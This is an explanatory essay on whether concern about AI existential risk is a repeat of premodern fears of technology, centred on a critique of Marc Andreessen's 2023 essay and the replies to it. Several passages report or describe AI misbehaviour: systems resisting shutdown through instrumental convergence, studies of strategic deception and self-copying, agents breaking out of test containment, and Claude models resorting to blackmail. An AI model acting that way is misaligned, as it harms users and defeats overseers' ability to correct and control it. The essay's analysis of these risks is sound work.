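# Premodern fears of technology and the appeal to rationality in debates on AI risk

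## The dispute and the terms it uses

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often draw on history. Some writers hold that people have always feared new technology, that most of what they feared did not happen, and that alarm about AI is the same reflex. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in a 2023 essay. People who worry about AI reply that they have given reasons for their concern, and that a list of earlier scares does not answer those reasons.

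Columnists were still making the historical argument in September 2026. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, listed "killer bots" alongside earlier fears of grey goo (runaway self-copying nanomachines) and genetically modified "Frankenfoods", and recalled that 1940s newspapers had warned that the first electronic computers were a monster that might soon be in control. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, attributed the alarm to a mixture of end-of-the-world hysteria and Luddism, a byword for hostility to machines.

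Below, "the dismissal" means the argument that people can set concern about AI aside because it repeats earlier, mistaken fears of new technology. It is narrower than doubt about AI risk. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) distinguishes sceptics, who grant that AI poses some danger but question how much, from deniers, who refuse to take the danger seriously. A sceptic can argue that very capable machines are a long way off, or that engineers will be able to correct them, without appealing to earlier fears of technology.

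### The case for existential risk from AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term in this wide sense, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that most of the argument over AI is about extinction. They reconstruct the case for AI existential risk in five steps, which can be summarized as three claims.

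The first is about capability. AI systems may come to outperform people at most kinds of mental work, including planning, persuasion and the design of better AI. If a system can improve itself, and each improvement makes the next one easier, it could quickly become much more capable than people. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. Speed matters to the argument because a slower rise would give people more chances to notice and repair faults.

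It is also difficult to give such a system the right aims. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, and an incomplete instruction can go badly wrong when something powerful carries it out. The usual example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat, because his food turned to gold too. This problem is called misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Misalignment need not lead to disaster. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that people might still control a misaligned system if their safety measures were good enough.

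The last claim is that correction could fail. Almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on, keeps the aim it has and gathers resources. A sufficiently capable system might therefore resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals, without malice or fear of death, because shutdown would leave its task undone. Philosophers call this tendency instrumental convergence. On this argument, people would probably lose to a system much better than them at strategy, and they might not get a second try.

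People dispute each of these claims. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The usual reply is that a system could understand what people value without caring about it, just as a swindler may understand a victim's wishes. This shows that an intelligent system could be indifferent to human values, but not how likely that is.

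Experiments have begun to provide weak evidence on the matter. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of AI models on eight properties that a system would need in order to escape control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. They rated the evidence for loss of control overall as "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They found some positive evidence for most of the properties, but the evidence leaned against situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. None of the studies did well on external validity, meaning whether behaviour in an artificial test carries over to real use. The models covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the studies provide little evidence about the systems of late 2026.

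Official assessments changed during 2026. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that current systems did not pose immediate risks of loss of control, and that the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk were uncertain. By August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems were "an imminent concern". Neither document settles whether such systems would threaten human survival.

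### Other worries about AI

A person can reject everything in the case above and still worry about jobs, misuse and social harm, because those worries have other grounds. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, for instance, emphasizes the harms of existing systems and regards talk of existential threats as a distraction from them.

An AI system can be misused without being misaligned. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system built to find medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. The software did what its users asked. Misuse on a large enough scale, for example with an engineered pathogen, could be an existential risk, but the danger would come from people's intentions.

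The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that general-purpose AI could affect tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies. National studies from the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, but other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The report separately discusses AI's effects on people's independence of mind, and cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it.

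The dismissal tends to cover all of these at once. Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought that AI had the potential to "destroy humanity". Hammer calls this a sea change, based on a comparison with a December 2025 poll in which Americans split about evenly over data centres. But the two polls measured different opinions, since someone may dislike a data centre because of its noise or its draw on the local grid and have no opinion about extinction.

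Distinguishing these worries matters because history offers more evidence about some than about others. After earlier waves of automation, displaced workers often suffered hardship, and many workers' wages later rose strongly. That record gives economists some basis for forecasting AI's effect on jobs, although those who expect AI to surpass people at nearly all tasks doubt that the pattern will hold. There is no comparable record for loss of control, because no earlier machine could form a plan to avoid being switched off.

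### Moral panic and technophobia

A moral panic is a wave of public alarm out of proportion to the harm from a supposed threat to society. Two British researchers, Jock Young and Stanley Cohen, brought the phrase into sociology around 1970. Young was studying drug users, and Cohen was studying the national reaction to fights at seaside towns between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. Cohen's book on that reaction, *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, came out in 1972.

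In Cohen's account, a panic begins when a group or condition comes to look like a threat to society's values. The press simplifies and exaggerates the threat, the public grows anxious, and politicians, clergy and experts condemn it and propose remedies. Then the alarm fades, sometimes leaving new laws. The trouble may be real (the mods and rockers did fight), but the exaggeration makes the reaction a panic.

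That makes the label "moral panic" hard to apply while a dispute is still open. Excited news coverage, polls showing worry and hurried laws would follow a justified alarm too, so they cannot show that an alarm is unjustified. Anyone who calls concern about AI a moral panic first needs an estimate of the harm. Picardo (2026), in *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic*, applies Cohen's sequence to AI in schools and concedes that "we don't yet know the true size of the harm". Researchers may be able to measure how chatbots affect schoolwork, but nobody could measure an extinction afterwards. Any estimate of that harm has to rest on argument and indirect evidence, which the two sides dispute.

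Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, call the public alarm a moral panic, but find that it departs from Cohen's pattern in two ways. Much of the alarm comes from the heads and investors of the AI companies, whereas Cohen's alarmists were outsiders condemning somebody else. Its target is also an imagined, all-powerful machine instead of an unpopular group of people. They explain this as marketing, since warning that a product could end civilisation advertises its power. This may well be true of some executives, but it is weaker as an argument about the risk, because a person can profit from a correct warning and because some of those who give the warning have left the companies to do so. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found the field, left Google in 2023 to criticise the industry freely.

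Technophobia is fear of or aversion to technology as such. Some researchers include irrationality in the definition, but then anyone who calls a fear technophobic assumes it is irrational when they ought to show that it is. The plainer sense is more useful. Technophobia differs from an objection to one technology. For example, a tenant might refuse to have a gas heater without a flue in the bedroom because it can give off carbon monoxide. The tenant has named a harm and how it comes about, and anyone can check both. A heater with a flue, or an electric one, would remove the objection. A technophobic tenant would be uneasy about the electric heater too, and a certificate showing that it had passed safety tests would do little to reassure them.

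An objection with stated reasons differs from technophobia because the reasons can be examined, whatever the temperament of the person who gives them. The objection may still be wrong, if the tenant has misread the label, say, and a technophobe may by luck refuse a heater that really does leak. Someone who dislikes machines in general can also make a sound point about a particular one, so calling the tenant a technophobe does not show whether the heater leaks carbon monoxide.

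### What "premodern" covers

"Premodern" means before about 1500. Printing with movable type began in Europe around 1450, and its first two centuries count as a transition because the press was spreading through a society whose churches, universities and guilds were much older. Later cases are modern. The boundary is a convention, and historians place it differently depending on their purpose.

If "premodern" means before 1500, much of the usual evidence for an ancient fear of invention is modern, which is awkward for the argument that dismisses AI risk as a premodern fear. The Luddites broke machines in the 1810s, *Frankenstein* appeared in 1818, and the newspapers that Kitson recalls date from within living memory. Writers also use "premodern" to describe a credulous, easily frightened way of thinking, without referring to any particular century. Whether people before 1500 thought about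 their inventions in that way has to be determined from the cases.

### Two ways for technology to outrun human values

People who say that technology is outrunning human values may mean that technical power grows faster than the values, wisdom and institutions that steer its use. This worry, the lag concern, became prominent with nuclear weapons and does not depend on machines having aims. The system that proposed chemical weapons, for example, followed instructions, and any danger it posed came from what somebody might ask it to do.

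They may also mean that machines will act on aims that leave out human values, which is again misalignment. A prudent, peaceful and well-governed society could still build such a machine through a technical mistake. Better laws and more restraint would not be enough to correct that mistake, and a perfectly obedient machine would not make its owners wise.

In practice, the two can make each other worse. Companies or governments in a race may release systems they do not know how to check. People may also hand over more decisions to AI, because rivals are doing so or because the advice is usually good, until they can no longer follow what they have delegated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts this passive surrender as loss of control, alongside cases in which a system actively undermines its overseers. The following sections examine both the lag concern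 and misalignment, and an answer to one may not address the other.

### Two kinds of rationality

The advice to be rational about AI is similarly ambiguous. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing means to one's ends, whatever they are. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who has decided to give up smoking and therefore stops buying cigarettes and spends less time around smokers.

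Value rationality is reasoning about which ends are worth pursuing. The smoker reasoned this way earlier, when weighing the pleasure of cigarettes against a longer life and deciding that the longer life mattered more.

The two terms come from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), who used "value-rational" somewhat differently, to describe acting from a conviction that something is worthwhile in itself, whatever the results. Weber also saw that people can have one kind of rationality without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007) explains that the calculation and predictability of modern life help people to reach ends of their own choosing, but can also reduce them to cogs in an efficient machine whose purposes they never chose. A careful poisoner is instrumentally rational, and so is the misaligned system in the case for existential risk, which is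 dangerous because it is so good at finding ways to reach its goals.

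## Andreessen's 2023 essay and the call to "apply rationality instead"

Marc Andreessen helped create Mosaic, an early web browser, and later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, he published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), which gave the dismissal its best-known form. The essay discusses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He thinks the first four are mistaken and the fifth is correct. His answers on jobs and inequality are economic arguments that could be right even if everything he writes about older fears of technology is wrong. He uses the historical argument against alarm about AI in general and the fear of extinction in particular.

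### The argument in order

Andreessen begins by claiming that every technology that matters, from electric lighting and cars to radio and the internet, has sparked a moral panic, a "social contagion" that convinces people the technology will destroy the world or society. As evidence, he cites the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old warnings about inventions. He concedes that many new technologies, including some that did a great deal of good, have had bad outcomes, and that the existence of a panic does not mean there is nothing to worry about.

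Andreessen objects to the panic itself. He calls a moral panic irrational "by its very nature" because it inflates what may be a legitimate concern until people find it harder to deal with the serious part. The columnist Andrew Sharp (2026) drew a similar distinction in *Some of All Fears* in September 2026, calling anxiety about AI rational but the previous ten days of public conversation about it absurd. The distinction is fair, but it limits Andreessen's argument, because if people can panic about a legitimate concern, their panic doesn't settle whether the concern is legitimate.

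Andreessen next turns to motives, using the economists' term "Baptists and Bootleggers". It refers to two groups that wanted alcohol prohibition in the United States in the 1920s. Baptists sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and smugglers made fortunes once legal sales had stopped. For Andreessen, the Baptists of AI sincerely believe in catastrophe. The Bootleggers are company heads who would profit from rules that keep out smaller competitors, and probably also academics and campaigners who are paid to raise the alarm. He then concedes that impugning people's motives is not enough, and promises to consider their arguments on the merits.

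Andreessen's remark about premodern people comes in his answer to the fear of extinction. He writes that the fear of our own technology rising up and destroying us is "deeply coded into our culture", and his examples are the Greek myth of Prometheus, Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and the red-eyed robot of the *Terminator* films. He allows that such stories may have served a purpose, since fire can burn down a city. But he argues that they leave out the far greater benefits of technology, and in practice stir up emotion at the expense of analysis. He concludes that we don't have to react this way just because "premodern man freaked out like this", since we can "apply rationality instead".

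Andreessen then calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. It has no goals because it is not alive, he says, and it will not come alive any more than a toaster will. He calls the opposing view unscientific because its holders offer no way to test it, and he attributes their support for it to vanity, salaries and membership of an apocalyptic cult.

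Near the end he shares one fear, saying there is "no question" that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He would respond with existing criminal law and with AI built for defence, because he thinks only a totalitarian world government could enforce a ban. He sees the greatest risk as China leading the world in AI, and so he argues that American companies should build as fast as they can.

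### The premises of the dismissal

Andreessen does not set out his argument in steps, and he leaves some of it unstated. The version below adds what the argument needs to reach its conclusion.

1. Every important new technology has set off a moral panic.
2. The harms that people feared in those panics mostly did not happen, or were small beside the benefits.
3. The panics grew out of an old, inherited fear that human inventions will destroy their makers, and not out of evidence about the technology in question.
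4. Concern about AI grows out of the same fear.
5. AI is a tool like earlier tools, with no goals of its own, so the old fear is no more reasonable now than it was before.

Conclusion: people can set concern about AI aside.

Historical cases can test the first three premises. Premise 2 is about most cases, so a long run of correctly predicted disasters would refute it, but a single one would not. Premises 4 and 5 are about AI and the people who worry about it, so historical cases cannot establish them.

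Even if all five are true, the conclusion is only probable. A long record of false alarms is a good reason to expect the next one to be false if we know nothing else about it. But it is a poor answer to someone who gives specific reasons for concern, especially when the stakes are high. A 1 in 100 risk that would be acceptable if it meant a spoiled dinner is too high if it means losing a city.

Andreessen's concessions also weaken the argument. If many technologies led to bad outcomes, some of the people who worried about them were presumably right, and a reader would want to know how many. In marginal notes on the essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs points out that Andreessen lists the inventions he approves of but, apart from fire, gives almost no examples of harmful ones. Jacobs also asks whether anyone has correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, why the Pessimists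 Archive leaves those people out.

Andreessen concedes more about misuse than he seems to notice. He reassures readers about extinction by saying that people control AI, but this is no comfort when those people are terrorists. He lists creating a bioweapon among the crimes that AI might assist. Such a weapon could threaten human survival, so he has not ruled out extinction by that route.

### Goals without life

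In philosophy, a category error is the mistake of giving one kind of thing a property that only another kind can have, as when someone asks what colour Tuesday is. Andreessen claims that only living things can have goals. If he is right, the case for existential risk fails at its first step, whatever the evidence.

But that case uses the word "goal" in a sense that requires neither life nor feeling. A chess program, for example, looks at its possible moves and its opponent's possible replies, scores the resulting positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, and plays the move with the best score. If the opponent blocks one attack, the program finds another. It steers towards checkmate from a huge range of positions, and an opponent who expects this will predict its moves far better than one who thinks about its circuits. The program can have a goal in this sense without enjoying winning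 or knowing that it is playing.

Some chess programs have learned the game from only the rules and the results of their own practice games. They learned to guard their queens without being told to, because a side that loses its queen usually loses the game. The argument that a capable AI system would resist being switched off has the same form, since staying on would help the system achieve almost any other aim.

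A chess program acts only on a board, and anyone can turn it off mid-game. The example therefore refutes the claim that machines cannot have goals, but leaves open whether any AI system has dangerous ones and whether people could correct it. Answering those questions requires looking at how real systems behave. In 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke out of containment during a test and carried out a hack, an incident that Sharp mentions in the same column. People can dispute how much such incidents matter. Jerry Kaplan discusses them with Claire Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, and still thinks the warnings of doom are mistaken. But that dispute is about evidence, and there would be nothing to dispute if the idea of a machine with goals made no sense.

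Early in the essay, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", but a few pages later he describes AI as only code that wants nothing. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. A defender could reasonably reply that "compassionate" is shorthand for behaving as a compassionate tutor would, but "goal" can be shorthand in the same way. A machine that behaves exactly as if it had a harmful goal would do the same harm as one that really had it.

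### Evolution and design

Andreessen gave a better version of the argument a few weeks later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. The interviewer, technology analyst Ben Thompson, suggested that chimpanzees might once have told each other not to worry about the arrival of cleverer humans. Andreessen answered that humans and chimpanzees both evolved through conflict, which leaves living things with a drive to fight and dominate. People build AI as a tool, he said, and "it has what we design into it".

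This is a serious answer to the fear that a machine will crave power as a tyrant does. Many people do have that fear, and there is no obvious reason why software, which has no warring ancestors, should develop such a craving. But the case for existential risk does not depend on it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, explained the worry on the podcast Clearer Thinking without mentioning hostility. He said that if a very powerful system does not care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

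Soares also disputes the idea that people design what is in these systems. When ordinary software misbehaves, he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, programmers can usually find, understand and fix the fault. The makers of modern AI instead gather enormous amounts of computing power and data and run a process that tunes the system automatically. When Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened a reporter in 2023, there was no faulty line of code to find. Andreessen told Thompson that AI is "math and code" that anyone can learn about from a textbook. People can learn about the tuning process that way, but not what a particular system has learned to do.

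In a 2023 reply to the essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the related point that the engineers who built the Chernobyl nuclear power plant did not want it to melt down. People owned and ran the plant and had every reason to keep it safe, but that did not give them control of it.

In its report on the interview, Fortune (2023) highlighted another of Andreessen's reassurances, that AI is a "technical development" that responds to prompts. That was a fair description of the chatbots of 2023, which answered one question at a time. By late 2026 companies were selling agents that work through long tasks on their own, browsing the web, sending email and spending money. These agents still start from a person's instruction, but they choose many of the steps themselves.

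### Paperclips and moral reasoning

Thompson also asked about accidents, using a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. Somebody tells a very capable AI system to make paperclips, and it turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Andreessen thinks this story is contradictory because the machine would have to be clever enough to evade every control and build its own power supply, yet so stupid that it cares about nothing but paperclips.

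Bostrom's answer is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, intelligence is skill at reaching goals, so the paperclip machine is highly intelligent. Its goal looks stupid to us because we judge it by our own goals. Andreessen assumes that a mind that reasons well enough would see that paperclips do not matter. Some philosophers hold that reason can discover what is worth wanting, but this is contested, and Andreessen gives no argument for it.

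Andreessen himself expects machines that are more intelligent than people but have no will or drive of their own. This also separates intelligence from motives, so Thompson asked whether the two sides were having an "orthogonality face-off". Andreessen replied that his opponents' theory was like the Marxist idea of false consciousness, since it requires a thing that behaves in none of the ways one would expect. His reply did not address this problem in his own position. If intelligence brings sensible goals with it, AI will have goals, and if it does not, a highly intelligent machine could have a foolish goal.

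Andreessen's best evidence was that anyone could have a good discussion of a moral problem with a chatbot. He thought this already disproved the claim that such systems are incapable of moral reasoning. It was a fair objection to the crudest version of the paperclip story, because systems that learn from an enormous quantity of human writing pick up a great deal about what people care about. Few of the early writers on AI risk expected this to come so easily. But a system that can reason about morality may not act on its conclusions, just as the swindler understands a victim's wishes without respecting them. A model can explain why breaking into a stranger's computer is wrong and then do it in the course of a task.

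### The demand for a test

In the essay, Andreessen asks those who fear extinction what their testable hypothesis is, what would show it to be false, and how anyone would know that we were entering a danger zone. These are good questions, and in 2023 the people he was criticising did not have very good answers to the last one.

Thompson made the same demand of him, asking what finding would change his mind. Andreessen replied by asking whether current systems were seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of the earth. They were not, and they still are not. But a test of this kind would give a clear result only when it was too late to use it. A useful test would detect danger earlier, as measuring the strain on a bridge can show that it is unsafe before it falls.

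Researchers can test smaller claims on which the larger one depends, as they did in the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues graded. The mixed results are evidence against the charge that the hypothesis is untestable, and also against treating it as established.

In the Stratechery interview, Andreessen proposed that instead of speculating, engineers should build a thing, test it, find out what its risks are and then work out how to contain them. He thinks people have done this with every technology in history, and that if they had insisted on precaution first, they would have gone without fire, the wheel and the microchip. This is the nearest he comes to defining the rationality he recommends, and it is good advice for most inventions. But it depends on people being able to survive their errors and learn from them. Those who fear loss of control doubt this, because they think people might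 not get a second attempt with a sufficiently capable system.

### Bootleggers and cults

Andreessen's comparison with Prohibition is a plausible theory about lobbying. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010. Reformers hoped it would deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but by his account those banks are now much larger. Big AI companies might likewise gain from licensing rules that a start-up could not afford to meet. That is a good reason to read a proposed rule closely, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Andreessen himself writes that the Bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right".

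In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers the suspicion about motives by pointing to who shares the worry. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Alexander adds that the heads of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This makes it very unlikely that the worry began as a business strategy, but it is weaker evidence that the worry is correct, because a whole profession can be wrong.

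Jacobs points out that Andreessen examines other people's interests but never mentions that he becomes richer as AI succeeds. Jacobs also followed one of the links Andreessen gives for people "paid to attack AI" and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. Both observations undermine the essay's tone. But a financial interest doesn't make someone wrong, whether it is Andreessen's investments or a safety researcher's salary.

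Andreessen's charge of cultishness is more elaborate. He starts from Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a fundamental transformation of society is coming. In his version, the transformation is the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events that alone can change the world are bans on AI and air strikes on data centres. The air strikes refer to an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that governments should be willing to destroy a data centre that broke an international ban. Jacobs objects that Yudkowsky is about as far from a typical critic of AI as one can get.

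The definition also applies to more people than Andreessen intends. He himself predicts a golden age for the arts and, if machines replaced all human labour, a "material utopia". Anyone who forecasts a very large change will fit much of the description, and such changes sometimes happen.

Even if the description fits perfectly, inferring that the belief is false from the way people came to hold it would be what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A man may believe that his house is on fire because of a dream, and the house may be on fire. But if members of a group would believe in a coming catastrophe whatever the evidence, neither their confidence nor their number is evidence that it is coming. Their arguments are unaffected, because someone who has never met them can still check what they argue. So if Andreessen could prove the cult charge, it would be a reason to ignore how frightened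 these people are and look only at their arguments.

The same goes for a gentler explanation he offered in 2024, in Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*. He applied to AI a joke by the novelist Douglas Adams that people find normal whatever existed when they were born, find exciting whatever is invented while they are young, and think anything invented after they turn 35 is against the natural order. The joke is a decent guide to how people feel about new technology, but it doesn't help determine whether a 60-year-old is right or wrong about AI.

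Several readers complained that the essay promises a discussion on the merits but never delivers one. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, Point Nine, objects that Andreessen psychoanalyses his opponents and offers only one sentence on the issue itself, the one about AI not being alive. That is a little unfair, since he also raises testing. Jacobs's version of the complaint carries weight because he agrees with Andreessen's conclusion. He sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still thinks that calling people cultists doesn't answer them.

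### "Whose human values?"

Andreessen's answer to the fear that AI will ruin society is about censorship. He takes "AI alignment", the usual name for research on giving AI systems the right aims, to mean control over what chatbots may say. He writes that alignment with human values sounds harmless until one asks whose values they are. Based on his experience with social media, he expects any system for restricting terrible content to grow until officials and activists use it against opinions they dislike. Jacobs replies that the people who fear extinction are mostly not the ones who want speech codes, and that there could be no laws if every power open to abuse were illegitimate.

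Whose values should count is a real and unsettled question, but it arises for systems that do what somebody wants. A misaligned system, in the sense used in the case for existential risk, pursues aims that none of the people disagreeing hold, so it would fail by all their standards. In this part of the essay, Andreessen also makes a prediction that is hard to reconcile with his comparison of AI to a toaster. He writes that AI will probably be "the control layer for everything in the world", and that how people allow it to operate may matter more than anything else ever has. If so, premise 5, that AI is a tool like earlier tools, cannot be quite right, since no earlier tool had such a role.

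### The manifesto

In October 2023 Andreessen published a broader statement, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. His June essay had at least addressed the fears one at a time, whereas the manifesto lists enemies. In the passage quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), he includes "existential risk", sustainability, tech ethics, risk management and the precautionary principle among the names for a campaign of demoralization that has lasted six decades. Axios replied that the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was showing what happens when people neglect risk management. Andreessen had cited Bankman-Fried in June for the opposite purpose, as a former donor to the AI risk "cult", though neither use of him has much bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

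The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied to the manifesto in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He accepts that technological progress has probably done more than anything else to improve human life, but he calls it the techno-optimist's fallacy to infer from this that each new technology is good. He writes that it was good that people learned to dry herbs and make matches, but that the invention of cigarettes was not so great. Drug research is generally good, but cheaper fentanyl has been a disaster. Yglesias thinks that activists greatly exaggerated the dangers of nuclear power, and he is angry about the result, but he notes that disposing of the waste carelessly would still be a bad idea.

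His objection applies to the earlier essay too. Premises 1 and 2, about past panics and how they turned out, describe technology as a whole, but the conclusion is about one technology. Yglesias asks readers to imagine that aliens with advanced machines will arrive tomorrow. Most people would be both excited and frightened, and hearing that technology has usually been good for us would not calm them. Ocean-going ships were a great technical advance, but they were very bad for the peoples of the Americas.

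One of his readers defended the optimists, suggesting they believe only that activists and officials are bad judges of which technologies to allow, so letting them choose does more harm than allowing everything. This position is more careful and may be right about many industries. But it concerns who should decide, and it does not support the conclusion that there is nothing to be concerned about.

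### Andreessen's later answers

Andreessen has kept to his main argument. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, from August 2025, Andreessen and Ellis (2025) discussed cycles of optimism and fear around new technologies, and Andreessen again described AI as code and compared the debate to the one over nuclear power. On 1 January 2026, his firm reissued the podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) had defended the manifesto. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, from May 2026, Andreessen and Rogan (2026) talked about the public's growing fear of automation and surveillance, and Andreessen predicted that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive.

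Andreessen made a different kind of argument in April 2026. According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), a podcast summary from his firm, he said that both utopians and doomers expect change too quickly, because a world of eight billion people is messy and slow to adapt. This is ordinary scepticism about timing. It doesn't depend on tracing fears of AI to premodern fears or on a theory of cults, and someone worried about AI could accept much of it.

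Andreessen also responded to reports that Anthropic's Claude models had resorted to blackmail. Anthropic had traced the behaviour to writing about dangerous AI in the training data, and Andreessen concluded that people who predicted doom had written the material that taught the models to behave this way. His suggested remedy, keeping such material out of the training data, may well help. But by accepting this explanation, he gives up his 2023 position that an AI system simply has "what we design into it". If a system can absorb a tendency to blackmail from stories it was never meant to imitate, its makers have to find out what else it has absorbed. Andreessen is here treating misalignment as a fault that engineers can correct, as most alignment researchers do.

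### The argument in politics

The essay had a political purpose from the start. The Information reported that in early June 2023 Andreessen's partner Martin Casado was meeting regulators in Washington to counter the alarms raised by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. By June 2026 Andreessen was a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), the announcement of a public conversation at CSIS, a Washington think tank. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The announcement's summary, by Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), covers productivity, competition with China, energy and the regulations that Andreessen regards as the main barriers to progress, but not extinction.

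Politicians have taken up some parts of the argument but not others. Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and he warned against "hand-wringing about safety". Andreessen had also used "hand-wringing" in 2023, to describe the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb. Vance also said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. This is the Bootlegger argument, which legislators can apply without accepting any claim about ancient fears.

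President Donald Trump went further in September 2026, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. A hoax involves deliberate deception, so this accusation too is closer to the charge against the Bootleggers than to premodern panic, in which people are sincerely afraid. Trump's tone then changed. In October he announced a task force on AI, and in early November, according to Reuters, he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, while still opposing robust regulation.

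Opposition to regulation thus outlasted the claim that the danger was invented, and it came to rely more on rivalry with China. Andreessen had also made that argument in 2023, and Patel had replied that much of the harm from China building advanced AI first would come from its giving no thought to alignment. China's government may care a great deal about keeping its AI obedient. But anyone who fears a Chinese system because nobody has checked its aims accepts that unchecked aims are dangerous, and an American system could have them too.

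## Prometheus, the golem and Frankenstein: what the old stories warn against

Andreessen's evidence for an inherited fear of inventions comes from stories, and of the three he names, only the myth of Prometheus is premodern. Stories are an imperfect guide to what people felt, since most surviving ones are those that poets and scholars chose to write down. But if the fear is as old and deep as he thinks, old stories should include inventions that turn on their makers, and narrators who conclude that nobody should have built such things. A few old stories come close, but in most of them something else goes wrong.

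### Three versions of Prometheus

The oldest surviving version of the Prometheus story is in Hesiod's *Theogony*, a Greek poem from around 700 BCE. The clever god Prometheus divided an ox and tried to trick Zeus, the king of the gods, into taking the bones, hidden under shining fat, instead of the meat. Zeus was angry and refused to let people have fire. Prometheus stole it for them in a hollow fennel stalk, so Zeus chained him up and sent an eagle to eat his liver, which grew back every night.

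Zeus punished people as well. He had the smith god Hephaestus mould a woman, Pandora, out of earth. Hesiod adds in *Works and Days* that Pandora took the lid off a jar and let out sickness and sorrow. Prometheus had warned his brother Epimetheus never to accept a present from Zeus, but Epimetheus took Pandora in and understood his mistake only afterwards.

Fire itself harms nobody in either poem. Hesiod calls it a blessing, and Zeus punishes people for having it because Prometheus cheated him. Pandora is the nearest thing to a dangerous machine. In Smithsonian magazine's *Was Talos, the Bronze Automaton Who Guarded the Island of Crete*, the classicist Adrienne Mayor compares her to an AI agent created for infiltration and disruption. But Pandora does exactly what Zeus intended, so the comparison fits the misuse of a machine, not a machine that escapes its maker.

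*Prometheus Bound*, an Athenian tragedy, presents technology much more favorably. It was traditionally attributed to Aeschylus, but modern scholars usually attribute it to an unknown playwright. Prometheus, chained to a rock, recalls that people lived like ants in sunless caves before he taught them to build houses, follow the seasons, count, write, harness animals, sail, mix medicines and find metals. Zeus, a new and tyrannical ruler in this play, had wanted to wipe out humanity. The chorus tells Prometheus not to help mortals "beyond reason", but it is worried about his suffering, not about what people will do with their new skills.

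The third version is part of an argument about education in Plato's *Protagoras*, written in the early fourth century BCE. Protagoras, who earned his living by teaching young men to be good citizens, tells the myth. Socrates doubts that anyone can teach this. He says that Athenians take advice on a craft only from experts but listen to everybody on questions of government. Protagoras offers to reply with either a fable or an argument, and starts with the fable because he thinks it will be more agreeable.

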